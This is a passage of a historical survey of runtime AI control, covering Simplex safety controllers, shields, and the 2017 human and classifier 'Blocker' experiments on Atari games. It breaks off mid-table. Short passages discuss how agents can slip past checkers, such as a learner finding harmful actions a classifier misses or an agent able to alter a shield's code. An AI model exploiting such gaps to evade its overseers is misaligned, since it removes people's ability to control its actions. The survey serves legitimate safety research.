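# The history of runtime AI control research, from intervention blockers to trusted monitoring

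## What runtime control is and what it assumes

Runtime control is the practice of checking an AI agent's actions while the agent operates, with the power to block, replace or stop them. An agent here is any program that repeatedly acts on an environment to pursue an objective, such as a controller that flies a drone, a neural network that plays a video game or a language model that runs commands on a company's computers. The checker can be a person, a piece of software or a second AI model, and it intervenes after the agent chooses an action but before the action has consequences.

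Engineers were building checks of this kind for aircraft and industrial machinery by the 1990s. In 2017 two groups of researchers who did not cite each other applied them to programs that learn by trial and error. One group used human overseers and classifiers that imitated them; the other used shields, which are checkers computed from written rules. In the 2020s researchers applied such checks to language models, including untrusted models, whose developers cannot rule out that the model is working against them. These communities used different terms, but the researchers studying learning agents shared one idea of what an agent is.

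### The loop between agent and environment

That picture comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from the results of its own actions. At each time step, the agent observes the current situation, called the state, and proposes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well things went by the designer's standard. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting this policy to maximize its total reward.

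The mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, write it as five items, (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T is the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the present state and action. R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The one real restriction, called the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

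*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in Communications of the ACM, illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid. When the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches the intended cell, 4B, with probability p. With probability 1 − p, the wind carries it into cell 5B, which contains a building. The drone's earlier path does not affect these probabilities.

Nothing in the loop described so far keeps the drone away from the building. Saunders and colleagues point out that a learner with no predictive model of its environment and no prior knowledge will avoid a disastrous action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized for it. Learning this way does no harm in a video game.

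### Pass, block, replace, penalize

The natural place for a checker is the point where the action leaves the agent. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes this setup in general terms, with a program that controls the channels between agent and environment on a human's behalf. The program treats the agent as a black box, so it works with any learning algorithm.

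Their example is a small grid with lava pits. The goal is worth +1, a lava pit −200 and every other cell 0. The program passes on the harmless steps the agent proposes but blocks any step into the lava. When it blocks a step, the environment receives no action, and the agent learns that it is still in the same cell. The program also gives the agent a reward of −200 or lower, which makes it less likely to try the step again. The agent isn't told that anyone intervened, so as far as it can observe, the bad result came from the environment itself.

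The remaining move is to replace the action with a safe one. This is necessary wherever standing still is not an option, as for a car in moving traffic. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule with two functions. The first, φ(s, a), equals 1 if the checker has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The second, ψ(s), supplies a safe substitute for state s. The environment then receives

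- a, if φ(s, a) = 1;
- ψ(s), if φ(s, a) = 0.

The substitute can be a fixed fallback, such as braking, or a random draw from the safe actions. It can also be the safe action nearest to the one the agent proposed. If an agent proposes steering 20 degrees to the left and anything beyond 12 degrees is unsafe, the nearest safe action is 12 degrees. This method needs a measure of distance between actions, which a list of unrelated commands may not have. A checker can also block unsafe actions in advance by removing them from the agent's options.

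Unlike the other moves, penalizing on its own lets the harm happen and only discourages the agent from repeating it. When it is combined with replacement, the agent proposes one action and the environment executes another, so the designer has to decide which action should get the credit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) discusses this choice. If the proposed action is punished, the agent learns that it was a bad idea. If it receives the substitute's reward, the agent has no reason to stop proposing it, since the checker replaces it with something safe every time. Either way, the checker has to stay on after training ends. Krasowski and colleagues found in tests on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that a penalty at each intervention improved training.

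### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many checkers, such as classifiers, give each proposed action a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the checker blocks the action. The checker can err by letting a harmful action through (a false negative) or by blocking a harmless one (a false positive).

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a classifier scores each action. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

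| Block if the score is above | False negatives (of 10 harmful) | False positives (of 990 harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 300 |

All three rows use the same classifier. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and because harmful actions are rare, the false positives rise steeply. In the last row, only 10 of the 310 blocked actions were harmful. Which row is best depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If a false negative does 50 times the damage of a false positive, the damage totals are 205, 90 and 300, so the middle threshold is best. If it does 1,000 times the damage, the totals are 4,005, 1,040 and 300, so the lowest threshold is best.

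Designers of physical systems face the same choice. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) contrast elevator doors with an F-16 system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Elevator doors should almost never miss a person in the way, but some false alarms are tolerable because passengers can take the stairs if the doors keep reopening. On the F-16, false alarms must also be very rare. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A false positive could therefore leave them without the system's protection when they later need it.

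Checkers that work by proof err on the side of caution. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, the checker may reject safe actions but never passes an unsafe one, as long as its model of the environment covers everything relevant to safety. Some shields make the caution adjustable by permitting any action that keeps the risk of disaster within a chosen limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a test with a simulated drone in wind, using limits of 0, 3 and 5 percent over the next 20 steps. The zero-risk shield made the drone take the long way around a building, which lowered its final reward. With the other two shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield, but it had more safety violations than with the zero-risk shield.

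### How this differs from training

Training changes the actions an agent proposes, whereas a runtime check changes the actions that are carried out and can leave the agent itself unchanged. Designers commonly make a learning agent safer through training by penalizing unsafe actions in the reward or by adding a separate cost that the agent has to keep low. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the reward does not guarantee safety, because the designer may leave something out of it and the agent may then exploit the gap. Even with a correct reward, a trained agent can meet situations unlike any it trained on. They still see a case for training, because it needs no explicit model of the environment and suits tasks where an unsafe action does no major damage.

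The two approaches combine easily, and neither makes the other redundant. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a runtime check should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

The boundary between runtime control and review after the event is less clear. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and use "oversight" for review after the fact, policy and governance. Runtime control is narrower than their "control", which includes training a model to refuse certain requests. Runtime control includes a check on an action that has just happened if the check can stop the agent from going further, but it excludes a yearly audit. Some cases depend on where the system's edge is drawn. Manheim and Homewood's example is a factory line with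 a quality inspector at the end, which a manager could describe as one system with a control inside it or as two systems, one overseeing the other.

### Seven assumptions

Runtime control works only under certain conditions. The following seven recur throughout its history, though few methods need all of them equally.

1. Someone can say which actions are unacceptable. A person can do this case by case, and Saunders and colleagues relied on that: they called an action a catastrophe if the human overseer deemed it unacceptable under any circumstances, even early in training. A learning car may drive too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. The alternative is to write rules in advance, which usually requires a model of the environment as well, and the protection then extends only as far as the model. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that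 the camera software recognized the obstacle. Manheim and Homewood hold that control needs either limits defined beforehand or immediate human judgment. If the context changes or the agent's scope of action has no bounds, they think engineers cannot design limits that work.

2. The check comes before the action takes effect. Saunders and colleagues put the least time a person needs for one observation at a tenth of a second, which rules out tasks that are fast by nature. A computer environment can run more slowly to suit the overseer, but then the agent may learn too slowly to be of use. Software checks are quicker, and for something like a fuel injector they are the only choice. The assumption matters less where someone can undo the action afterwards.

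3. A safe substitute exists. Hobbs and colleagues use a car heading for a wall. If the distance to the wall is d and the strongest braking is 1 unit, the car can stop in time only at speeds up to √(2d). At a distance of 8 the limit is 4. A car doing 5 has not hit anything yet, but every action open to it ends in the wall. A checker therefore has to intervene while a way out remains, and pass only those actions that leave another safe action available at the next step. If the agent starts in a state with a safe action, and every approved action leads to another such state, safety follows by induction for the whole run. What counts as a fallback depends on the machine. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so its designers may give it a safe circle to fly. If no safe action exists to begin with, the practical remedy in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is to lower the safety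 requirement.

4. The checker is simpler or more reliable than the agent. Otherwise the doubts about the agent apply equally to the checker. The argument in favor is that safety is often a smaller problem than performance. A checker that keeps a car on the road need not know how to drive well, and Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying it does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point about learning algorithms. Against this, Saunders and colleagues doubted that hand-written programs could recognize danger in complex settings, where accidents take many forms. Both views can be right, for different tasks. Recent work in robotics has moved further from the simple checker: in *UniIntervene++* (2026) the component that decides when to intervene is itself a learning agent, with a human takeover kept in reserve.

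5. Harm shows in the current state and one proposed action. The Markov decision process makes this look harmless, since the state is supposed to contain everything relevant to what happens next. Real checkers often have less to go on, and even a complete state may need a good deal of foresight to interpret. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just beforehand can prevent it, and they restricted their experiments to that kind. Losing a point in the video game Pong often fails the test, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. Shields handle some delayed harms by calculating ahead. A car approaching a cliff, in the example of Alshiekh and colleagues, has to slow down long before anything abnormal is visible. Neither approach deals easily with a harm made up of many steps that are each innocent.

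6. Enough human attention is affordable. Abel and colleagues found the workload of a live overseer so heavy that they had a program play the human's part in their experiments. Saunders and colleagues used real people, and estimated that with a more careful agent, which seldom attempts anything catastrophic, it would take 110 days of labeling to teach a classifier one very simple rule. Written rules shift the labor to the start, when someone has to write them and model the environment. Cost is also not the only problem. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve decisions may be there only to tick a box, in a process that gives their judgment no real room. The burden has not gone away, and according to *UniIntervene++* most methods for training robots with human takeovers still leave the operator to watch, to decide when to step in and to supply the correction.

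7. The agent is not trying to defeat the check. This needs some care, because an agent can get past a checker without trying to. A learner that explores widely may stumble on a harmful action that the classifier scores as safe, and if the action pays, the learner will repeat it. Saunders and colleagues saw this happen in one of their games. It is a different matter if the agent can reason about the checker and choose its actions accordingly. Shields look less exposed, since their guarantee holds whatever the agent proposes. But the guarantee covers only the actions in the model, and an agent able to alter the shield's own code would be outside it.

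### Resemblance and descent

With so few moves available, people who have never read each other's work are likely to arrive at similar designs. Claiming that one method was derived from another therefore requires evidence beyond their similarity, such as a citation, a shared author or an acknowledgment.

*Trial without Error*, published by Saunders and colleagues in July 2017, builds on a paper by Abel and colleagues, which it cites as the team's own earlier work and with which it shares two authors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, published by Alshiekh and colleagues that August, states that it adopted the shield from a 2015 paper on enforcing rules in reactive systems. Only resemblance links the two 2017 papers. Both put a checker between a learning agent and an Atari game, but neither cites the other. They cite the same 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning and the same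 software for running Atari games, which explains a good part of the likeness. The missing citations do not prove independence, since ideas also travel by conversation. Hobbs and colleagues cite both lines of work in a later survey, but this does not show that one came from the other.

Shared words are even weaker evidence. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) at NASA describe a flight software design in which a "trusted" controller takes over when an "untrusted" one violates a safety property. "Untrusted" here means only that nobody has verified the software. Researchers on language models use the same two words, but they call a model untrusted when it may be working against its developers.

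## Safety controllers in engineered systems, 1990s to 2015

The practice of keeping a verified controller ready to take over from an unverified one goes back at least to the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Simplex was designed to let factories and defense systems change their software while running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager opposed the change because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

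The standard protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and use the majority output. This guards against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, which every copy shares. It also makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones, however good the upgrade is. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues therefore allowed the controllers to give different outputs, as long as each kept the machine within the same requirements. They compare this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which work far less well than a pressurized cabin but also keep the passengers alive.

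### Two controllers and a switch

Simplex divides control of a machine among three pieces of software. The complex controller does the machine's normal work and performs well, but nobody has verified it, usually because it is too complicated. The safety controller is simple enough to verify and does little beyond keeping the machine out of danger. In every control cycle, the decision module chooses which controller's command the machine carries out.

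That choice depends on two sets of states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) calls a state admissible if it violates none of the safety conditions, and recoverable if, in addition, the safety controller could take over at that moment and keep every later state admissible. Recoverability depends on the safety controller as well as the machine, so a controller that brakes more gently has fewer recoverable states.

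In the earlier example of a car heading for a wall, the car can still stop from distance 8 if its speed is at most 4. At a speed of 5, its state is admissible but not recoverable. The decision module has to switch before the speed reaches 4, because it acts only once per cycle. Suppose a cycle lasts one second and the car can accelerate as hard as it can brake. If the car is at distance 8 with a speed of 3 and the complex controller accelerates fully for one cycle, the car will be at distance 4.5 with a speed of 4, and it needs a distance of 8 to stop from that speed. At distance 8, the module therefore has to switch at any speed above about 2.2. If it checks ten times a second, that threshold rises to about 3.8.

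*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a common technique in which designers shrink the recoverable region by the most that the state can change in one cycle, and the module switches when the state leaves the smaller region. A less cautious module works out what would happen if the machine obeyed the complex controller's actual command for one cycle and the safety controller from then on. With one-second cycles, the car at distance 8 and speed 3 may coast, because it would reach distance 5 and need only 4.5 to stop, but it may not accelerate.

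The recoverable region takes one line of algebra to find for a car approaching a wall, but it is hard to find for most machines. According to Abdi and colleagues, the original method approximates the machine by linear equations, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state and u the command. An optimization program then finds a rule for the safety controller, u = Kx, and a matrix P with two properties. Every state with xᵀPx < 1 meets the safety conditions, and xᵀPx shrinks for as long as the safety controller is in charge. A machine that starts inside this region therefore stays inside it. Engineers used the method for systems as complicated as automated landing maneuvers for an F-16. But a region computed this way can be much smaller than the true one, and the module then takes over needlessly. The problem persists. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction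 from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the way designers characterize the recoverable region still constrains the switching logic.

The module also has to decide when to hand control back. Rapid switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, so the module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) waits until the machine has settled under the safety controller.

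### What engineers verified

Engineers had to verify the safety controller and the decision module, but not the complex controller. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Bubble sort is slow but easy to prove correct. A system can also use a much faster program that nobody can verify, as long as that program can only rearrange the items and the system then checks in a single pass that they are in order. If the check fails or time runs out, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if a human replaces the fast program.

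Physical control is harder in that it may be impossible to tell whether a single command is correct. The decision module instead checks whether the safety controller could still cope with the result. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and complex. The secondary controller used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilize. "Simple" here means mature and well understood, which is a looser standard than formal proof.

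Abdi and colleagues point out that the original design stopped protecting the machine if an operating system crash disabled the safety controller or the decision module. One remedy was to move both onto separate hardware. They instead kept everything on one processor and had the safety controller run first, placing its command in the queue for the machine's motors. The decision module runs last and may overwrite that command with the complex controller's. If the software crashes after the safety controller has finished, a safe command is already in the queue. The whole system then restarts fast enough to meet the next deadline.

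### Malware in the controller

Early runtime safety research considered deliberate attacks as well as accidental bugs and crashes. The 1995 report describes a version of Simplex with three computers. One, the leader, controls the machine while the other two monitor whether the requirements hold. If they detect a violation, they replace the leader within two sampling periods. Sha and colleagues state as a theorem that this arrangement tolerates "malicious attempts" confined to one computer. They also built a demonstration and reported that even an attacker with full administrator rights on one of the computers could not degrade the control.

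*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, including Sha, 2012) presented the Secure System Simplex Architecture and made malicious attacks, a side issue in 1995, its main subject. It started from the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that had reprogrammed industrial controllers and damaged the equipment attached to them. In one instance the worm set a motor to 1,410 hertz and then to 2 hertz, when its normal range was 807 to 1,210, while the operators' readings looked normal. Mohan and colleagues assumed that such malware might already have taken over the complex controller, and they designed the rest of the system to protect the machinery anyway, rather than to keep the malware out.

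In the prototype, the complex controller ran on an ordinary computer and balanced an upright rod on a moving cart. The safety controller and decision module ran on a separate programmable chip, which had to be trusted. The chip also timed each run of the control program. The running time of such programs varies little, and this one took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds. If a run's time fell outside a slightly wider range, the safety controller took over.

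To imitate malware, the team added loops of extra arithmetic to the program. Even the shortest loop pushed the running time out of its normal range, and the chip could detect such a change within 5.7 microseconds. For comparison, the team had the complex controller apply full voltage to topple the rod, and monitored only the rod and cart, as the original Simplex would. Detection then took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds. (A table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 per second take 100.) The timing result is weak evidence that the chip would catch a capable attacker, since the added loops made no attempt to look normal. The machine's safety does not depend on the timing check, though, because the decision module still checks the physical state when the timing looks normal.

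Mohan and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that Simplex protects only against dangers its designers identified in advance. If the decision module had not been monitoring for speed changes like those Stuxnet caused, it would have let them through.

Early designers considered attacks as well as accidents, though accidents were their priority. Mohan and colleagues write that earlier uses of Simplex mainly helped verify complex systems. Simplex extended naturally to malware because its guarantee covers every command the complex controller might issue, whether a bug or an intruder produced it. Attacks differ from accidents mainly in what they can do to the checker. As late as 2017, Abdi and colleagues assumed that faults could stop the safety controller and decision module from producing output but never alter that output. That is reasonable for the crashes they had in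 mind, but an attacker might alter the output, which is why S3A needed separate trusted hardware. The 1995 and 2012 work both considered malice from an intruder, but not a controller with harmful aims of its own.

### Shields for hardware designs

Designers of digital circuits had a similar problem with verification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) begins with designs too complex to verify. Alshiekh and colleagues later took the shield for learning agents from this paper. Model checking, an automated way to prove that a design satisfies rules in temporal logic, can run out of time or memory on a large design, and it cannot be used on a component bought from another company without its source code. Designers can instead generate a correct design automatically from its specification, but the specification must describe every aspect of the design, and writing it can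 be as hard as building the circuit.

Bloem and colleagues proposed enforcing only a few critical rules. Their method computes a small circuit, called a shield, that reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects the outputs when necessary. Because the method uses only the rules to compute the shield, the same shield works with any design.

Their main example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The full controller may depend on car sensors, pedestrian buttons, neighboring lights and even the weather, but three rules cover the worst dangers:

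1. The two roads never have green at the same time.
2. Both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
3. Green never passes from one road to the other without both being red in between.

A shield that always showed red to both roads would satisfy all three but make the crossing useless. Bloem and colleagues therefore required the shield to change the output only when necessary, and then as little as possible. The shield also has to act immediately, because a circuit must produce an output at every clock tick. It therefore can't use earlier enforcement methods for software, which halted the program, inserted or suppressed actions, or held actions back until they proved safe.

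The first two rules need only a table of forbidden outputs. The third needs memory, and it makes corrections ambiguous. For example, if the farm road has green and the design's next output is green for both roads, the shield could keep green for the farm road alone or turn both lights red. It cannot determine which output a correct design would have produced, so it tracks both possibilities until later outputs resolve the ambiguity.

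To compute the shield, Bloem and colleagues turned the problem into a safety game. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, then the system chooses the outputs, and the system loses if it reaches a forbidden state. A standard algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the system can always avoid forbidden states, whatever the environment does. This region serves the same purpose as the recoverable region in Simplex. The shield intervenes when the design would leave the winning region, which may happen some steps before the design would break a rule.

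After a violation, the shield may alter the outputs for at most k steps in a row. The method first looks for a shield with k = 1 and raises k if none exists. If the design violates the rules again during the recovery, the shield still enforces them but no longer minimizes its changes.

The program produced a shield for the traffic light in a fraction of a second, using 5 memory elements and 41 logic gates. Bloem and colleagues planted two bugs in a textbook traffic controller, and the shield corrected each by changing a single output. They also tested an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared data channel. A planted counting error made the arbiter begin a new transfer too early. The shield blocked the transfer, but the arbiter carried on as if it were under way, and the two were back in sync only after the arbiter had treated the transfer as finished.

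They then combined more and more of the arbiter's rules to see how the method scaled, on a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Rules enforced together | States needed to express them | Outputs | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 7.8 seconds |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 65 seconds |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 242 seconds |
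| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | over an hour |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 6 | over an hour |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 6 | over an hour |

These times do not depend on the size of the design, which was the aim of the method, but they rise quickly as the rules become more numerous or complex. Bloem and colleagues reply that the critical rules of a real system are usually fewer and simpler. Their tests on ten common patterns of rules give this some support, since most took under a second. In one exception, lengthening the deadline from 12 steps to 16 raised the time from 5.4 seconds to 377 and the size of the shield from 2,901 gates to 13,140.

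### Runtime assurance for learned controllers

Engineers came to call these methods runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues write that the main controller can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, because the check does not depend on how the controller works inside. They open with a case from May 2016 in which the main controller, a student pilot flying an F-16, passed out in a hard turn. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its automatic collision-avoidance system leveled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

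The same independence made the approach attractive for neural networks, which are very hard to verify. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes one adaptation, the Neural Simplex Architecture, in which a neural network serves as the complex controller and a verified controller backs it up. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception, where the learned component identifies what is around a vehicle but does not steer it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases runtime protection on Simplex where complete verification is infeasible.

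These designs left one costly requirement in place, which was that someone had to verify the backup controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace this step. In each cycle:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with this command and is meant to end in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as a parked car.
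3. The decision module simulates the plan. If every state along the way and afterwards is admissible, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

The system starts with a safe plan, and the module only ever replaces one safe plan with another, so by induction there is always a safe plan to follow. This holds even if both controllers are wrong, as long as the decision module is correct. The paper notes that this guarantee proves little on its own, because a module that rejected every new plan would also be safe. It therefore also proves that the main controller's commands are always carried out if it proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, and the backup controller and decision module never miss a safe plan.

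Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that flew toward one another across a circle. The backup controller used collision-avoidance neural networks designed for two aircraft. When used alone with three aircraft, these networks let two come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Both systems kept four aircraft safe, but the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet for Black-Box Simplex, which changed their direct routes less. With 15 aircraft, the closest approach under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet.

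The drawbacks are that this approach requires more computation during operation and that the decision module needs an accurate model of the machine. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for sensor errors and small disturbances, and the module could still compute the range of possible outcomes in about two milliseconds. They did not allow for these in the aircraft tests, where they used the same F-16 model to make the predictions and simulate the flights.

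## Human blockers on Atari games, 2017

Simplex and the methods that grew out of it depend on a model that predicts what each command will do to the machine. A program that learns by trial and error usually starts without such a model and finds out what its actions do by taking them. Researchers use the term exploration for taking an action that does not look best on present knowledge in order to learn from the result. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named safe exploration, which means exploring without doing serious harm, as one of five practical research problems. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet to find out what happens.

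Common exploration methods do nothing to avoid such dangers. Some occasionally choose an action at random, and others treat every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise. Amodei and colleagues thought that a little prior knowledge could often help an agent avoid dangerous actions. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. In practice, designers often hand-coded an override, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. For an agent that runs a power grid, there could be too many to list.

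A person watching the agent does not need a complete list of dangerous actions. Amodei and colleagues considered having the agent check risky actions with a human and foresaw the main difficulties. The agent might explore too much, or too fast, for anyone to keep up. It would also have to judge which actions were risky enough to ask about and find something safe to do while it waited for an answer.

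"Trial without Error" mentions that exploration in an Atari game can do only limited damage, such as losing points. That made the games convenient for testing a safety method. Researchers could declare a harmless event forbidden and count how often the learner caused it.

### From a lookup table to a classifier

In January 2017, Abel and colleagues published the scheme described earlier, in which a program between the agent and the environment blocks steps into lava. The program also stores each blocked combination of state and action in a table. After the agent has tried every catastrophic action once, the table is complete and the human can "retire".

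Abel and colleagues also proved that a person can block usefully without knowing the best action. If the person can estimate the long-run value of each action with an error of at most β, they can block any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. This rule never blocks the best action, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's estimate is at most β too high. Any action the person allows is at most 4β worse than the best one. If β is 5 points, the agent can still take an action 20 points worse than the best one, but not one that is 200 points worse.

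The researchers tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong. Catcher has no catastrophes, so they added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit, and a program blocked actions that would break the limit. Across 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent had a total reward about five times worse than the protected agent's, though by the end it played almost as well. The protected agent was expected to do better, since it could not break the speed limit. The more useful finding was that blocking did not seem to disrupt learning, even though the agent kept observing results that did not fit the game's normal rules.

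A table doesn't work when the agent sees images, because almost every screen is new. For that case, Abel and colleagues proposed storing every action the human had allowed or blocked, training a classifier on these examples and testing it on examples held back from training. If it passed, it would replace the human. Owain Evans, a co-author at the University of Oxford, presented the same plan in a talk that month. His slides, *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* (Evans, 2017), list two problems, "efficiency, robust generalization", and both arose in the Atari experiments.

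### How the Blocker worked

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues, including Evans, carried out this plan with real human overseers. They called the classifier the Blocker. The procedure had three phases:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame while a new agent began to learn a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, a safe action took its place and the agent received a penalty. Two of the authors, Saunders and Sastry, did the watching.
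2. The researchers paused the game and trained the Blocker, an image-recognition network, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the human would have blocked it.
3. The Blocker took over, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

Saunders and colleagues left the Blocker in control permanently so that the protection would last even if the agent took random actions or forgot what it had learned. The Blocker stopped learning at the end of the second phase, so it could not forget in the same way.

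The Blocker gave each proposed action a score and blocked the action if the score was above a threshold. Because the researchers wanted no false negatives, they started with a very low threshold and raised it until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game.

The slides of a later talk by Evans, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, show how the Blocker performed in Pong, where the paddle had to stay out of a zone at the bottom of the screen. The human had always intervened before the paddle came within 20 units of the zone, so the training data contained no closer positions. The Blocker correctly stopped downward moves at distances just above 20 and allowed them from about 23, where blocking would have restricted the agent needlessly. At distances below 20, where it had no examples, it still blocked every downward move, but it also blocked most upward moves, which was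 unnecessary.

### The stipulated catastrophes

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues had to define what counted as one in each game. They also had to choose what to do with a blocked action.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | What happened to a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | "Up" replaced it |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing |
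| Road Runner | The character loses a life on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again |

Some of these catastrophes resemble real ones more than others. The Pong rule is purely a toy example, since being at the bottom of the screen is harmless in the ordinary game. Losing a life in Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's character, is closer to a real accident because it can happen in more ways and the game itself normally discourages it.

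All three catastrophes were locally avoidable, so an overseer with no skill at the game could prevent them just by seeing that one was imminent and knowing an action that would avert it.

This choice favored the method. In later slides, Evans acknowledges that many catastrophes, in Atari and elsewhere, are hard to block at the last moment. A truck speeding on a slippery road is one example, and in some games a player has to play very well from the start to score points without ever dying. Evans suggests wide safety margins as a partial answer, with the human blocking well before an action becomes dangerous. This leaves room for slow reactions and may give the classifier a simpler concept to learn, but it also stops the agent from taking some safe actions.

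### Results in the three games

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker overseeing them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but at the lower rate the character still dies about a thousand times in ten million frames.

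Blocking changes the game for the agent, since some of its actions have no effect or are replaced by others. Saunders and colleagues had considered that this might make the games harder to learn, but they found no sign of it. The blocked agents improved faster than agents that only received penalties, and they earned much more reward overall.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with. The researchers applied it to agents with different network designs, one with a different learning algorithm and one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents still mastered the game. This is good evidence that the Blocker had learned the rule rather than one agent's habits. However, the rule was very simple and depended on little more than the height of the paddle and the direction of the next move.

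### Why penalties alone did not work

The researchers compared blocking with a penalty-only baseline. In the baseline, a human again blocked catastrophes during the first phase. After that, nothing blocked them, and the agent received a large penalty for each one it caused. This agent could not be expected to avoid every catastrophe, but in principle it could become safe after a small number of mistakes.

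In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty for a catastrophe was larger than the most reward an agent could earn in a whole game, so an agent could never come out ahead by causing one. The penalty could not be that large in Space Invaders, because the learning algorithm counted every reward as +1 or −1. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

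One possible reason was chance. The Pong agent picked actions at random according to the probabilities it assigned them, so it would sometimes take even an action it rated as very poor. The other was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old lessons while they learn new ones, which is unrelated to the catastrophes defined for the experiment. To separate the two explanations, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent attempted a catastrophe, which shows roughly what would have happened without the Blocker. They then switched off the random choice, the learning or both.

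| Attempted catastrophes per game of Pong | Agent keeps learning | Learning switched off |
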